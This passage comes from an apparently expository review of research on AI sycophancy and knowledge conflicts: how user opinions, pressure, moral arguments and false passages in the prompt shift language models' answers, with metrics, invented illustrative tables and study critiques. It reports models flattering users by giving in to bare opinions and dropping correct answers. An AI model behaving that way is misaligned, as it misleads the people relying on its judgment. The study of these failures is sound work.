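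The average effect over many questions is hard to interpret because most of the 240 stories had an obvious answer, which pulls the average down. The effect is probably much larger for a person who asks about one hard case. The same model can also get very different scores on two sets of questions just because one set contains more hard cases.

User opinions can also change a model's answers about obvious cases. Each of the three models that opinions moved most had 175 to 223 stories that it answered the same way every time, and those stories accounted for about half of the total effect. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times and again in the control, but it agreed with a user who said he was fairly confident it was wrong. Still, a model that gives the other answer up to about 13% of the time could plausibly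 give 21 identical answers.

### Pressure and the word "no"

Huang and Zhang then repeated the test with yes-or-no questions, asking in some conversations whether the action was wrong and in others whether it was acceptable. Without pressure, the models favored "yes" or "no" by at most 6.6 points. Under pressure, their answers often shifted towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain of the opposite verdict.

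An extra tendency to say "no" can distort a result in either direction. Suppose the model has said that an action was acceptable and the user says it was wrong. If the researcher then asks, "Was it acceptable?", the extra tendency looks like agreement with the user. If she asks, "Was it wrong?", it looks like resistance. Averaging the results from the two phrasings only partly corrects for this, because a phrasing that already gets "no" every time can't get it more often.

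The answer format also changed which models looked easiest to sway. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 21.7 points after the mild challenge when it could reply freely, but 4.2 when it had to answer yes or no. In free replies, ranking models by how far opinions moved them gave an order unrelated to ranking them by how far challenges moved them. Under yes-or-no questions, the two rankings correlated at 0.65, or 0.34 counting only the phrasing in which giving in means saying "yes".

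Even with the right control and format, a flip may be a correction. Huang and Zhang tested six of the models on a long calculation with a known answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by working through the numbers again. The share of its replies showing working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite lines, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any new working, and after a stated opinion it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A flip rate doesn't distinguish flips that come from recalculating from flips that come from giving in. On moral questions, a researcher can't use the right answer to separate them, but could check whether the model reconsiders the case before changing its verdict.

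### When the user gives an argument

None of the lines in SycoLens contains an argument. When a user says that pouring water on a wound was wrong, his opinion is the only reason the model has been given to agree. The test therefore measures compliance fairly well but provides almost no evidence about in-context updates. Claude Opus 5 ignored the bare opinion, and its score would be 0.0 whether or not a good argument would change its mind. We also cannot predict from the table above which models would respond to premises about animal suffering.

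In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) had one model try to talk another out of its decision in 100 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. They asked the second model for its decision in six different wordings, let the two models talk for four turns, and then asked again with the conversation in context. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others.

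The study's main measure was the average absolute change in the probability of choosing an action. With Llama 3.1 70B as the persuader and Claude 3 Haiku as its target, this was 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 in clear ones. That fits the later finding that models move most near their own boundary. Because an absolute change can't be negative, noise adds to it instead of cancelling out. If a model chose an action half the time both before and after the conversation, and a researcher drew ten answers each time, the measure would average about 0.18. Such noise can't explain 0.49, but it would exaggerate the gap between ambiguous and clear scenarios. The study also had no control conversation of the same length without persuasion.

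Researchers have since tested the successors of the models that resisted best in 2024, using matched controls and hundreds of thousands of conversations. But these newer tests mostly replaced the argument with a single line, so the near-zero figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra don't show that current models resist moral arguments better than Claude 3 Haiku did.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, come closer to measuring the effect of an argument. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 are strong preferences for opposite options. They then showed each model its earlier answer with a short argument for a different position on the scale. A control reminded the model of its earlier answer without an argument. For most models, they read the probability of each number directly from the model's output, which avoids sampling noise.

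All eight models moved towards the position in the argument, but they closed a smaller share of the gap when that position was further away. They closed 30% to 50% of the gap when it was one or two steps away, and 7% to 24% when it was four or more. On average, a model that starts at 2 would move to about 2.6 to 3.0 after reading an argument for 4. An argument for 6 would move it no further, to between about 2.3 and 3.0.

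Wang and Koch checked whether the distant positions had weaker arguments. They had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity, and taking the ratings into account changed the effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. They repeated the test with 17 factual questions and found no clear effect of distance, though this is a small set to compare with 78 dilemmas.

They regard the pattern as a bias that models picked up from people, since a view's closeness to one's own is not evidence for it. This seems too quick, because a person with a firm and well-considered moral view should not give it up after reading two sentences, and a model that starts at the far end of the scale may be in the same position. The design also can't show how much of the movement, if any, came from the argument, because the control removes both the argument and the position it supports. A model might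 have moved just as far if the prompt had only stated that position. A condition with the position alone would separate its effect from the argument's, as testing the endorsement alone would in the meat example.

### Comparing models with people

People who read a good argument often keep their view, so it isn't obvious how far a model ought to move. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changed their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, and in each pair both replies answered the same post but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed "their" view.

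The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of replies, compared with about half for a coin toss. They did no better or worse on posts about values, which were 44.7% of the total, than on posts about facts or policies. Emotional appeals alone persuaded people more often than models, while appeals to experience or authority combined with other kinds of appeal persuaded models more often than people.

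The models' mistakes depended strongly on their assigned role. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted an unpersuasive reply in 37.6% of all its judgments and rejected a persuasive one in 8.0%. When the prompt made it an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction, those figures became 8.6% and 38.2%. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model gives in more easily when the argument is addressed to it. That may be right, but an observer could also expect a reply to fail because most replies on the forum presumably do. That expectation would lead to more errors in the study, where half the replies were persuasive.

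The models were also defending opinions that the prompt assigned to them, so this experiment tests whether a model that has read one post by a stranger can predict what would persuade that person, not whether the model's own stated views change. Another person might not do much better, so the kappa of 0.178 would be easier to interpret beside the agreement between two human readers of the same reply.

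## When the text in the prompt overrides what the model learned in training

In the meat example, the model had already seen many texts about factory farming in training before it read the user's argument. The studies of moral answers measured how far an argument moves a model, but they didn't examine what happens to the model's original answer. Researchers know more about what happens with factual answers. They can find out what a model answers from its weights alone, put a passage with a different answer into the context, and see which answer the model gives.

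### Replacing Germany with Taiwan

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built such conflicts automatically. They started with a question, such as whom the United States fought in the First World War, and a passage containing the answer, Germany. A program then replaced every "Germany" in the passage with another place name, such as "Taiwan". They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, gave it the altered one, and sorted its replies into "Germany", "Taiwan" and anything else. If $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute, the memorization ratio is

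$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A model that says "Germany" 20% of the time, "Taiwan" 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 20/70, or about 0.29.

Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, an older language model, that they had further trained to answer questions from passages. They altered the passages to replace the original answer with a substitute. The version trained on general questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, a figure that reached 75% for a version trained on questions about news. Larger models were more likely to favor the memorized answer over the substitute. But when the researchers included altered passages in the training, the models almost stopped giving the memorized answer. How much a model relies on the passage therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

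Later researchers usually first ask the question without a passage, which is a more direct way to get the model's parametric answer. The researcher in the meat example got her 30% the same way.

### Measuring the change in nats

The memorization ratio counts only which answer the model gives, so it can miss smaller changes in the probabilities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that uses the whole distribution of answers. The persuasion score of a text $c$ for a question $q$ is

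$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

where $p(a \mid c, q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ when the text precedes the question and $p(a \mid q)$ is its probability otherwise. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the text changes nothing, and its unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For the meat example it is

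$$0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53 \text{ nats}.$$

This calculation uses the answers to the bare question as the baseline. Du and colleagues, however, formally define $p(a \mid q)$ as an average over the texts that might come before the question. Suppose only two such texts are possible, each equally likely: the user's argument, after which the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, and a defence of factory farming, after which it answers "yes" 10% of the time. The baseline is then 45%, and the score of the user's argument drops to 0.26 nats, though the model responds to it as before. Anyone comparing persuasion scores from different studies needs to know which baseline each one used.

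A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over the texts. The defence of farming scores 0.29, and the question's susceptibility is about 0.28. Susceptibility measures how much better one can predict the model's answer after learning which text it read, and for a yes-or-no question it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It also depends on which texts the researcher includes, so the model would look hard to sway if she chose only weak arguments.

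Du and colleagues tested the persuasion scores on Pythia, a family of small open models, with 122 kinds of factual question. To save computation, they looked only at next-token probabilities. They checked whether texts that got the model to give the text's answer scored higher than texts that left its answer unchanged. This was true for 59% of the open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", but for only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. The meat question is a yes-or-no question, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that the model had come to agree with the text.

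The divergence also doesn't show which way a text moved the model. If a model starts at 50%, a text that moves it to 80% and a text that moves it to 20% both score 0.19. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much closer a text brings the model's answers to a chosen target. The basic version of its targeted persuasion score is the change in the probability of the target answer. With "yes" as the target, the meat example scores 0.50, the same as its shift. The refined versions are more useful for moral ratings. If a model's rating moves from 2 to 3 on a scale that ends at 7, the probability of a 7 may still be zero, but a version that accounts for distance on the scale counts the move as progress towards 7.

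### What makes one passage work better than another

Longpre and colleagues altered one passage so that Mary Quant, a twentieth-century fashion designer, guards the gates of heaven, but the passage still calls her "the keeper of the 'keys to the kingdom'", which fits only Saint Peter. A model may keep its old answer because the rest of the passage supports it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) contrast this method with that of Xie and colleagues, who had a language model write the whole false passage. One such passage says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of France, cites a government website, and places the royal palace and the seat of government there. According to Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models followed coherent passages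 like this about 96% of the time. Models also follow the text more often when they are given more of it. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a question-answering model trained with many passages per question had a memorization ratio, which measures how often a model gives the memorized answer instead of the substituted one, below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

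Kortukov and colleagues thought that false passages were an unrealistic test, so they used real documents instead. They kept only questions that a model got wrong on its own, then gave it a document containing the right answer. Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer only 1.6% of the time on average, and Mixtral, a larger model, 2.2%. In about a fifth of cases, though, the models replaced their old answer with another wrong one. They were also more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a model that believes Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 would be harder to correct with a biography that mentions malaria as well as cholera, the disease he actually had.

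Familiar facts are harder to override. Du and colleagues compared real people and places with invented ones. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the real ones had significantly lower susceptibility scores for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the yes-or-no kinds. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer had appeared close together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

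Studies disagree on whether facts that change over time are easier to override than facts that don't. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) estimated how changeable a fact is from its number of Wikipedia edits, and found that passages shifted models' answers less on changeable facts. Another dataset, MULAN, gave the opposite result. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) ran each study's method on the other's data and found that the disagreement comes largely from the datasets. On a persuasion score that groups answers by meaning, Llama 2 Chat moved more on MULAN's changeable facts than on its fixed ones (7.12 against 5.95), but slightly less on *DYNAMICQA*'s changeable facts than on its fixed ones (6.61 against 6.86).

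MULAN is probably the better guide, because *DYNAMICQA* can classify the director of a film as a changeable fact just because people often edited the entry. It would also be sensible for a model to defer to the text more readily about who is president, since a document that contradicts its training may be newer. But MULAN's test has a different weakness in that it prompts the model to "imagine" that the altered fact is true and then complete a sentence, so a model that completes it accordingly has only followed an instruction.

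The wording of a claim also affects whether a model follows it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and tried them on 16 open models, testing each model only on facts it knew. A model counted as following the claim that London is the capital of France only if it then answered "no" when asked whether the capital was Paris and "yes" when asked whether it was London. Models followed claims more often than average when they were worded as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language, with an appeal to an authority, or in a tone suited to a small child. They followed claims less often when they were worded as questions, as somebody's belief ("My brother believes ...") or with a word like "might".

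Some of these differences are reasonable, since a brother's belief is weaker evidence about France than a reference book. But it is hard to see why talking to the model like a toddler should make a claim more credible. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more effective wordings, but a model can go along with a supposition without being persuaded of it.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the claims in the prompt less than smaller ones did. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed them less than base models, but one Qwen model followed them 18.1 percentage points more after instruction tuning. The effect of a user's wording therefore depends on choices the developer made in training.

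### Recalling an answer and copying one

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, different parts of the model raise the scores of different next words. A language model computes in layers, each with several attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Given the prompt "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", some of the computation raises the score of "Paris", as it would without the first sentence. Other parts carry "London" over from that sentence and raise its score. The model usually writes the word with the higher final score.

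Earlier researchers divided the influential attention heads into memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the passage. Switching off one kind shifted the model toward the other answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change with the kind of passage. They switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capital cities. Of the four heads that most affected its answers after a bare false sentence, two had the opposite effect after a coherent false paragraph. Switching off one of these two changed the probability of the passage's answer by 13 percentage points in one direction after the sentence and by 17 in the other direction after the paragraph. A head's effect depends on what the earlier layers pass to it,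 so a label based on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

Combining changes to several heads was also unreliable. After a coherent false paragraph, the unaltered model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the best head raised this to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think altering an early head changes the input of later heads, so the effects measured for those later heads no longer apply.

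A method called JuICE runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few attention heads that had pushed consistently in the desired direction across different kinds of conflict, and the second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. In tests on six open models, JuICE could make a model return to its remembered answer almost every time, even after a coherent false paragraph. This shows that the old answer is still available in the computation when the model gives the new one, which is unsurprising because the weights haven't changed. It doesn't show which answer, if either, the model treats as true. Researchers usually approach that question with probes of the model's activations.

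In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on her group's research, Augenstein (2025) reports on a comparison of many methods for changing how much a model relies on the prompt rather than on what it learned in training. The methods ranged from rewording the prompt to altering the model's internal computation, and none was clearly best. She also warns that tests with artificial passages exaggerate the problem of conflict between the two sources, because documents that a search system finds for real questions seldom contradict the model.

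### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata tested whether the effect of a passage depends on how the model interprets the task. He asked five recent models 450 questions, mostly on facts such as who directed a film, and paired each question with one false sentence. In one condition, the prompt contained only the sentence and the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. In a further test on 100 of the questions, he told the model to use its own knowledge instead of the document, which might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence.

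| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When given the opposite instruction, to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. For most models, how well known the fact was made little difference when the sentence stood alone, but it mattered after they had given their own answer. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its answer on 95.3% of the most obscure facts and 71.7% of the most famous.

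The user says that a new source disagrees in only one condition, so the earlier answer may not explain all of the difference from the sentence-alone condition. Without any passage, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already false. The paper has some errors in its text and references, and no other group has yet repeated the experiment.

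Still, such problems can't explain a change as large as 90 points from one instruction. When GPT-5.5 gives the false director's name, it is mostly treating the sentence as material it has been asked to work from, which is compliance by the definitions used here. However, the instruction is not a clean test of belief, because someone who learned a fact from a document and believed it might also leave it out when told to answer without using the document.

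### From asserted facts to moral arguments

The statement "The capital of France is London" gives the model no evidence beyond the statement itself. The user's argument about meat gives reasons, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. The model has probably read many accounts of factory farming, so the premise that the animals suffer severely fits its parametric knowledge. The context and the weights may then both support the new verdict, in which case the argument draws on what the model learned instead of overriding it. The method of the factual experiments applies more directly to the premises than to the verdict. A researcher could insert a passage claiming that broiler chickens feel no pain, then test whether the model accepts the claim and whether its verdict on eating them softens too.

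Telling the model to use its own knowledge would also have different effects in the two cases. After the false sentence about a film director, the instruction removes the only support for the new answer. After the argument about meat, the model could set the user's message aside and still rebuild most of the argument from what it learned in training about the animals and the small benefit of eating them. If its "yes" answers fell from 80% back to 30%, it might only have been complying when it said "yes", or it might have taken the instruction to mean that it should ignore those reasons as well.

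Familiarity may not protect a moral answer as it protects a famous fact. Texts usually agree on a famous fact, whereas the many texts about eating meat reach opposite verdicts. Jeripity Venkata measures familiarity and agreement separately. He measures the first, which he calls strength, by how often people view the Wikipedia page, and the second, uniqueness, by how rarely editors change the entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Only strength predicted resistance to the false sentence. But his questions were mostly about stable facts such as directors and authors, and he counted edits to a subject's whole entry. This makes the study a poor test of what happens when a model is trained on many texts that disagree.

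Models should treat moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, more like famous facts. On a contested question, the model may have no single answer from training. Its 30% could be a mixture of the verdicts in its training texts, adjusted by whatever its developers taught it about controversial topics. The model would then resemble one that is unsure of a fact, which fits Huang and Zhang's finding that models change their answers most on stories where those answers are already divided.

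The factual experiments mostly leave out questions with more than one correct answer, and Du, Kümpel and colleagues dropped all of them. If a database lists Benjamin Franklin as a politician, a scientist and an author, the claim that he was a dentist contradicts none of these. Similarly, if a model's answer is that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong for most people but acceptable for some, a passage's claim that it is wrong may not contradict that answer.

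The closest evidence comes from the disputed facts in *DYNAMICQA*, such as which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most. Using the persuasion score that groups answers by meaning, Dey and colleagues found that passages moved all three of the models they tested less on disputed facts than on fixed ones. Mistral, for example, scored 4.06 on disputed facts and 5.84 on fixed ones. This may mean that contested answers are harder to move, contrary to the finding about divided moral answers. It may also mean that the passages for disputed facts contradicted the models less to begin with, because *DYNAMICQA* includes purpose-written contradicting passages only for fixed and changeable facts.

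Copying could explain part of a moral shift, as it does of a factual one. The user's argument ends with "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong", and the researcher then asks whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A model could answer "yes" by matching the question to that sentence without using the premises. She can test this by deleting the conclusion and the endorsement, leaving only the premises. If the "yes" answers still rise to about 80%, the model must have drawn the conclusion itself or recalled it from similar arguments in training.

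If the text mentions the model's old verdict, the model might instead be less likely to change it. Kortukov and colleagues found that models keep a wrong answer more often when the document mentions it, and a careful moral argument often states the opposing view before answering it. If the finding carries over to moral arguments, a model could change its view less after reading a fair-minded argument than after a one-sided one, even though the fair-minded one gives better reasons.

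The order of the conversation also matters when comparing moral studies. In the meat example, the researcher asks separate copies of the model, so no copy has an earlier answer of its own in the conversation. Wang and Koch, and Huang and Zhang, include an earlier answer, and most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment gave way less when the conversation contained one. The fifty-point shift might therefore have been smaller if the researcher had asked the same model for a verdict before showing it the same argument.

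## Telling a response to reasons from agreement with the user

The user in the meat example gives an argument and also says he accepts its conclusion. Deleting the endorsement shows how much it adds to the shift, but not why. The fact that somebody finds a conclusion convincing is weak evidence for it, so a reasonable reader might shift their view a little. The model can also infer from the endorsement which answer would please the user. A researcher can separate these two effects by keeping the evidence the same and changing who holds the opinion.

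### One piece of evidence and three speakers

Researchers have tried this design on moral judgments. They asked language models how probable it was that an action in each of 500 short stories about everyday conduct was moral. In one story, Anna skips her friend Stacy's wedding because it is too far away. A model then supplied a fact that makes the action easier to excuse, for instance that Anna supports three children and can't take any more days off work. The models judged the action in three conditions: the prompt told them to suppose that the fact was true, a third person cited the fact as his reason for thinking the action moral, or the user cited it as his own reason.

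A model that gives a conclusion a higher probability after reading a relevant fact is responding to evidence. If the probability rises further when a third person draws that conclusion from the fact, the model is also giving some weight to another person's opinion. If it rises further still when the user draws the conclusion instead, that last increase comes from the user's position in the conversation, and only that increase should be called sycophancy.

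In the meat example, suppose the researcher asks the model for the probability that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and it answers 0.30. (The earlier 30% was a share of sampled answers, but we assume here that the stated probability is the same.) The evidence is an official inspection that found severe suffering on the farms. The table gives invented answers for each condition, with the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, beside each probability $p$.

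| What the model reads before the question | Stated probability | Log odds | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | −0.85 | |
| The inspection's finding | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.85 |
| The finding, cited by a third person who thinks eating the meat is wrong | 0.60 | 0.41 | +0.41 |
| The finding, cited by the user, who thinks eating the meat is wrong | 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.98 |

The finding and the user's identity each contribute 20 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, which allows for the starting point, the user's identity matters more, accounting for 0.98 of a total movement of 2.23, or 44%.

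### Checking the model against its own probabilities

The three conditions show what moved the model, but not whether 0.50 was a sensible response to the finding. The researcher can check this by seeing whether the model's answers fit together. She asks how likely an inspection would be to find severe suffering if eating the meat is wrong, and the model says 0.8. If eating the meat is not wrong, it says 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after the finding:

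$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.30}{0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 0.46.$$

The model's 0.50 is slightly too high. The 0.80 it gave after the user stated his opinion is 0.34 too high, unless that opinion is itself strong evidence.

This check works without a moral answer key because it doesn't test whether 0.30 was a good place to start, so a model that began at 0.99 could also pass. It does require the model's probabilities to be coherent. When the check was used on the stories, the model was asked for the overall probability of the evidence instead of the second likelihood. If the model put the overall probability of the finding at 0.20, the formula would give $0.24/0.20 = 1.2$, which is not a valid probability.

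The researchers tested six models, ranging from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable. Their averages combine results from the moral stories, forecasts of how conversations would end, and guesses about what different cultures find acceptable. When they asked directly for a probability, all six models gave a higher one to a view if the user held it. The shift in log odds ranged from 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama.

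The smallest Llama's response depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked how many times out of a given number it would give a certain answer, it moved 0.80 away from the user's view. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved towards the user's view under both ways of asking.

The user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error against Bayes' rule by about 0.10 in cases where the model had overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it by about the same amount where the model had underreacted. In the meat example, a model that moved only from 0.30 to 0.35 after the inspection would have underreacted. If the user's opinion then raised its estimate to 0.45, the estimate would almost exactly match the Bayesian answer, but for a reason unrelated to the inspection. A small error therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the user.

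The models had problems besides underreaction before any user spoke. In an earlier run on small open models, most tended to move in the opposite direction from the Bayesian answer when the evidence came as someone's argument. Mistral on the moral stories was one of the few exceptions. These models were already so far from rational updating that the user's influence would be hard to call a departure from it.

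The moral prompts also differed in how they presented the fact, which complicates the comparison. The plain condition told the model to suppose that the fact was known, whereas the other two gave it only as the speaker's reason. A model that doubted the speaker would change its judgment less in those two conditions, which could hide part of the effect of the speaker's opinion. The third person's prompt and the user's prompt differed only in who was speaking, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy.

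### An argument is not an observation

The inspection could have found healthy animals, so it makes sense to ask how probable its finding was. In the meat example, though, the model had probably met all the premises of the user's argument in training, and the argument adds the connection between them. A perfect Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would learn nothing from an argument whose premises it had already taken into account. Its probability would stay at 0.30, and any movement would be an error. But people often change their minds when somebody connects things they already knew, and this is usually reasonable.

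The method could be changed to treat the existence of the argument as the observation, but this would leave out the argument's content. The researcher would ask how likely it is that someone could produce an argument this good if the conclusion is true, and how likely if it is false. On a contested moral question, people have produced good arguments for both sides, so the two probabilities would be close and the model should hardly change its view. But someone who wants to know whether eating meat is wrong should care whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion, and the existence of a persuasive text is little evidence of either.

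The moral stories raise another difficulty. A model that excuses Anna when she has three children and no leave, but blames her when she can't be bothered to travel, may have applied the same principle to different facts. The inspection's finding likewise bears on the argument's factual premise, not its moral one. The Bayesian part of the method can therefore show how well a model uses facts in a moral judgment, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model has good grounds for adopting a new principle.

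The comparison between speakers avoids both objections because it doesn't use likelihoods. The researcher can show the model the whole argument about meat with no opinion attached, as a third person's view, and as the user's view. The argument is the same each time, so its quality can't explain a difference between the third-person and user conditions.

She can go further by having the user disagree with the argument. The user might write that he sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but that a friend sent him this argument and he would like an opinion on it. If the model answers "yes" about as often as it did with the argument alone, it is presumably following the argument. If it answers "yes" much less often, it is following the user. The control in the SycoLens test removed the user's line altogether. Here, the user states an opinion in both conditions, and only its direction changes.

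### How much the source matters

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, factual multiple-choice exam questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They then added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They attributed the claim to the user, a neutral third party, or a source that sounded credible, such as an expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed.

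The models followed the credible source's claim most often, then the user's unsupported claim, and the neutral third party's least often. The higher the past accuracy the prompt reported for a source, the more likely the models were to adopt its claim. When the user and an external source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, the models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy on factual questions is partly a failure of a generally useful process. Models need to revise their answers when the context contains new information, but they give the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

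The gap between the user and the neutral third party is the factual counterpart of the 0.98 in the meat example. On this evidence, models give a claim more weight when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party, but less than when it comes from a textbook. This ranking also explains a result that might otherwise look contradictory. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave small open models a short note with evidence for the right answer to a question they had got wrong. The models corrected themselves less often when the user offered the same content as his own claim than when it appeared as a reference note, by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The reference note sounded more authoritative than the user, whereas the moral stories compared the user only with another person.

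Models give weight to sources that nobody has checked. Shapira and colleagues found that an answer from a lookup tool was especially influential, and that most models shifted nearly as much when the user simply said the tool had returned it. In a moral conversation, a user might get a similar effect by writing that his ethics professor accepts the argument, even though the model can't check that the professor exists.

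### Pleasing the audience and learning from it

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. Under normative influence, people go along with others to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, they take what others say as evidence about what is true. Asch's subjects showed both. Letting a subject write his answer privately reduces normative influence, because nobody hears it, but leaves informational influence largely intact.

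Shapira and colleagues created an equivalent of the private answer by varying who the models were told would read their replies. In one condition, the user would see the reply and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. The models are unlikely to have simply overlooked the instruction, because a separate check showed that they understood who would be reading and could act on it when it mattered.

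This is decent evidence that the models were not shaping their answers for the person reading them. If they had been, the influence would have depended on surveillance, as the powerful speaker's did in Kelman's experiment. But the test has a weakness, because the models were told in both conditions that their scores depended only on factual correctness, which removes much of the incentive to flatter even when the user is reading. Without that statement, the difference might have been larger.

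Even a clean result would not rule out approval as the original cause. People tend to rate a reply more highly when it matches their own view, so training on their ratings could give a model a habit of agreeing that persists when nobody is watching and the model is not seeking approval in the conversation.

The distinction also works differently for moral questions. Informational influence makes sense on an exam question because the source may know the answer, but treating the user's verdict on the meat question as information assumes that he has some insight into right and wrong that the model lacks. A researcher could repeat the private-grader test with moral dilemmas, but telling the model that its score depended on correctness would imply that somebody had decided which moral answers were correct.

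### Resisting the user and resisting a good reason

A developer who wants an assistant that isn't sycophantic presumably wants two things. Pressure independence means that the user's opinion, insistence or displeasure makes no difference once the question and the evidence are fixed. With $q$ for the question, $e$ for the evidence and $u$ and $u'$ for any two attitudes the user might express, it requires

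$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, e, u) = P(\text{yes} \mid q, e, u').$$

Evidence responsiveness means that, with the user's attitude fixed, the answer changes in the right direction when the evidence does. If $e$ supports "yes" better than $e'$, it requires

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, e, u) > P(\text{yes} \mid q, e', u).$$

A model can satisfy pressure independence by never changing its answer. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from three invented models in the meat example. Each model reads the argument, with or without proof that a premise is false, from a user who either accepts or rejects the conclusion.

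| Model | Argument, user accepts | Argument, user rejects | Refuted argument, user accepts | Refuted argument, user rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Never moves | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows the reasons | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A test that varied only the user's attitude would give the same perfect score to a model that never changes its answer and a model that changes its answer only in response to reasons.

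Shapira and colleagues found that models that resist users also tend to resist good sources. They added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or the source endorse the correct answer, so that changing the answer would sometimes be an improvement. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the answer of a source described as reliable 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 barely distinguished between an unsupported user and a trustworthy source, with a gap of 6 points against 20 for Sonnet 5, though it looks much better if one counts only how often the models adopted the user's answer. On the log-odds scale, computed from these averages, the gaps are about 0.3 for Opus 5 and 2.6 for Sonnet 5.

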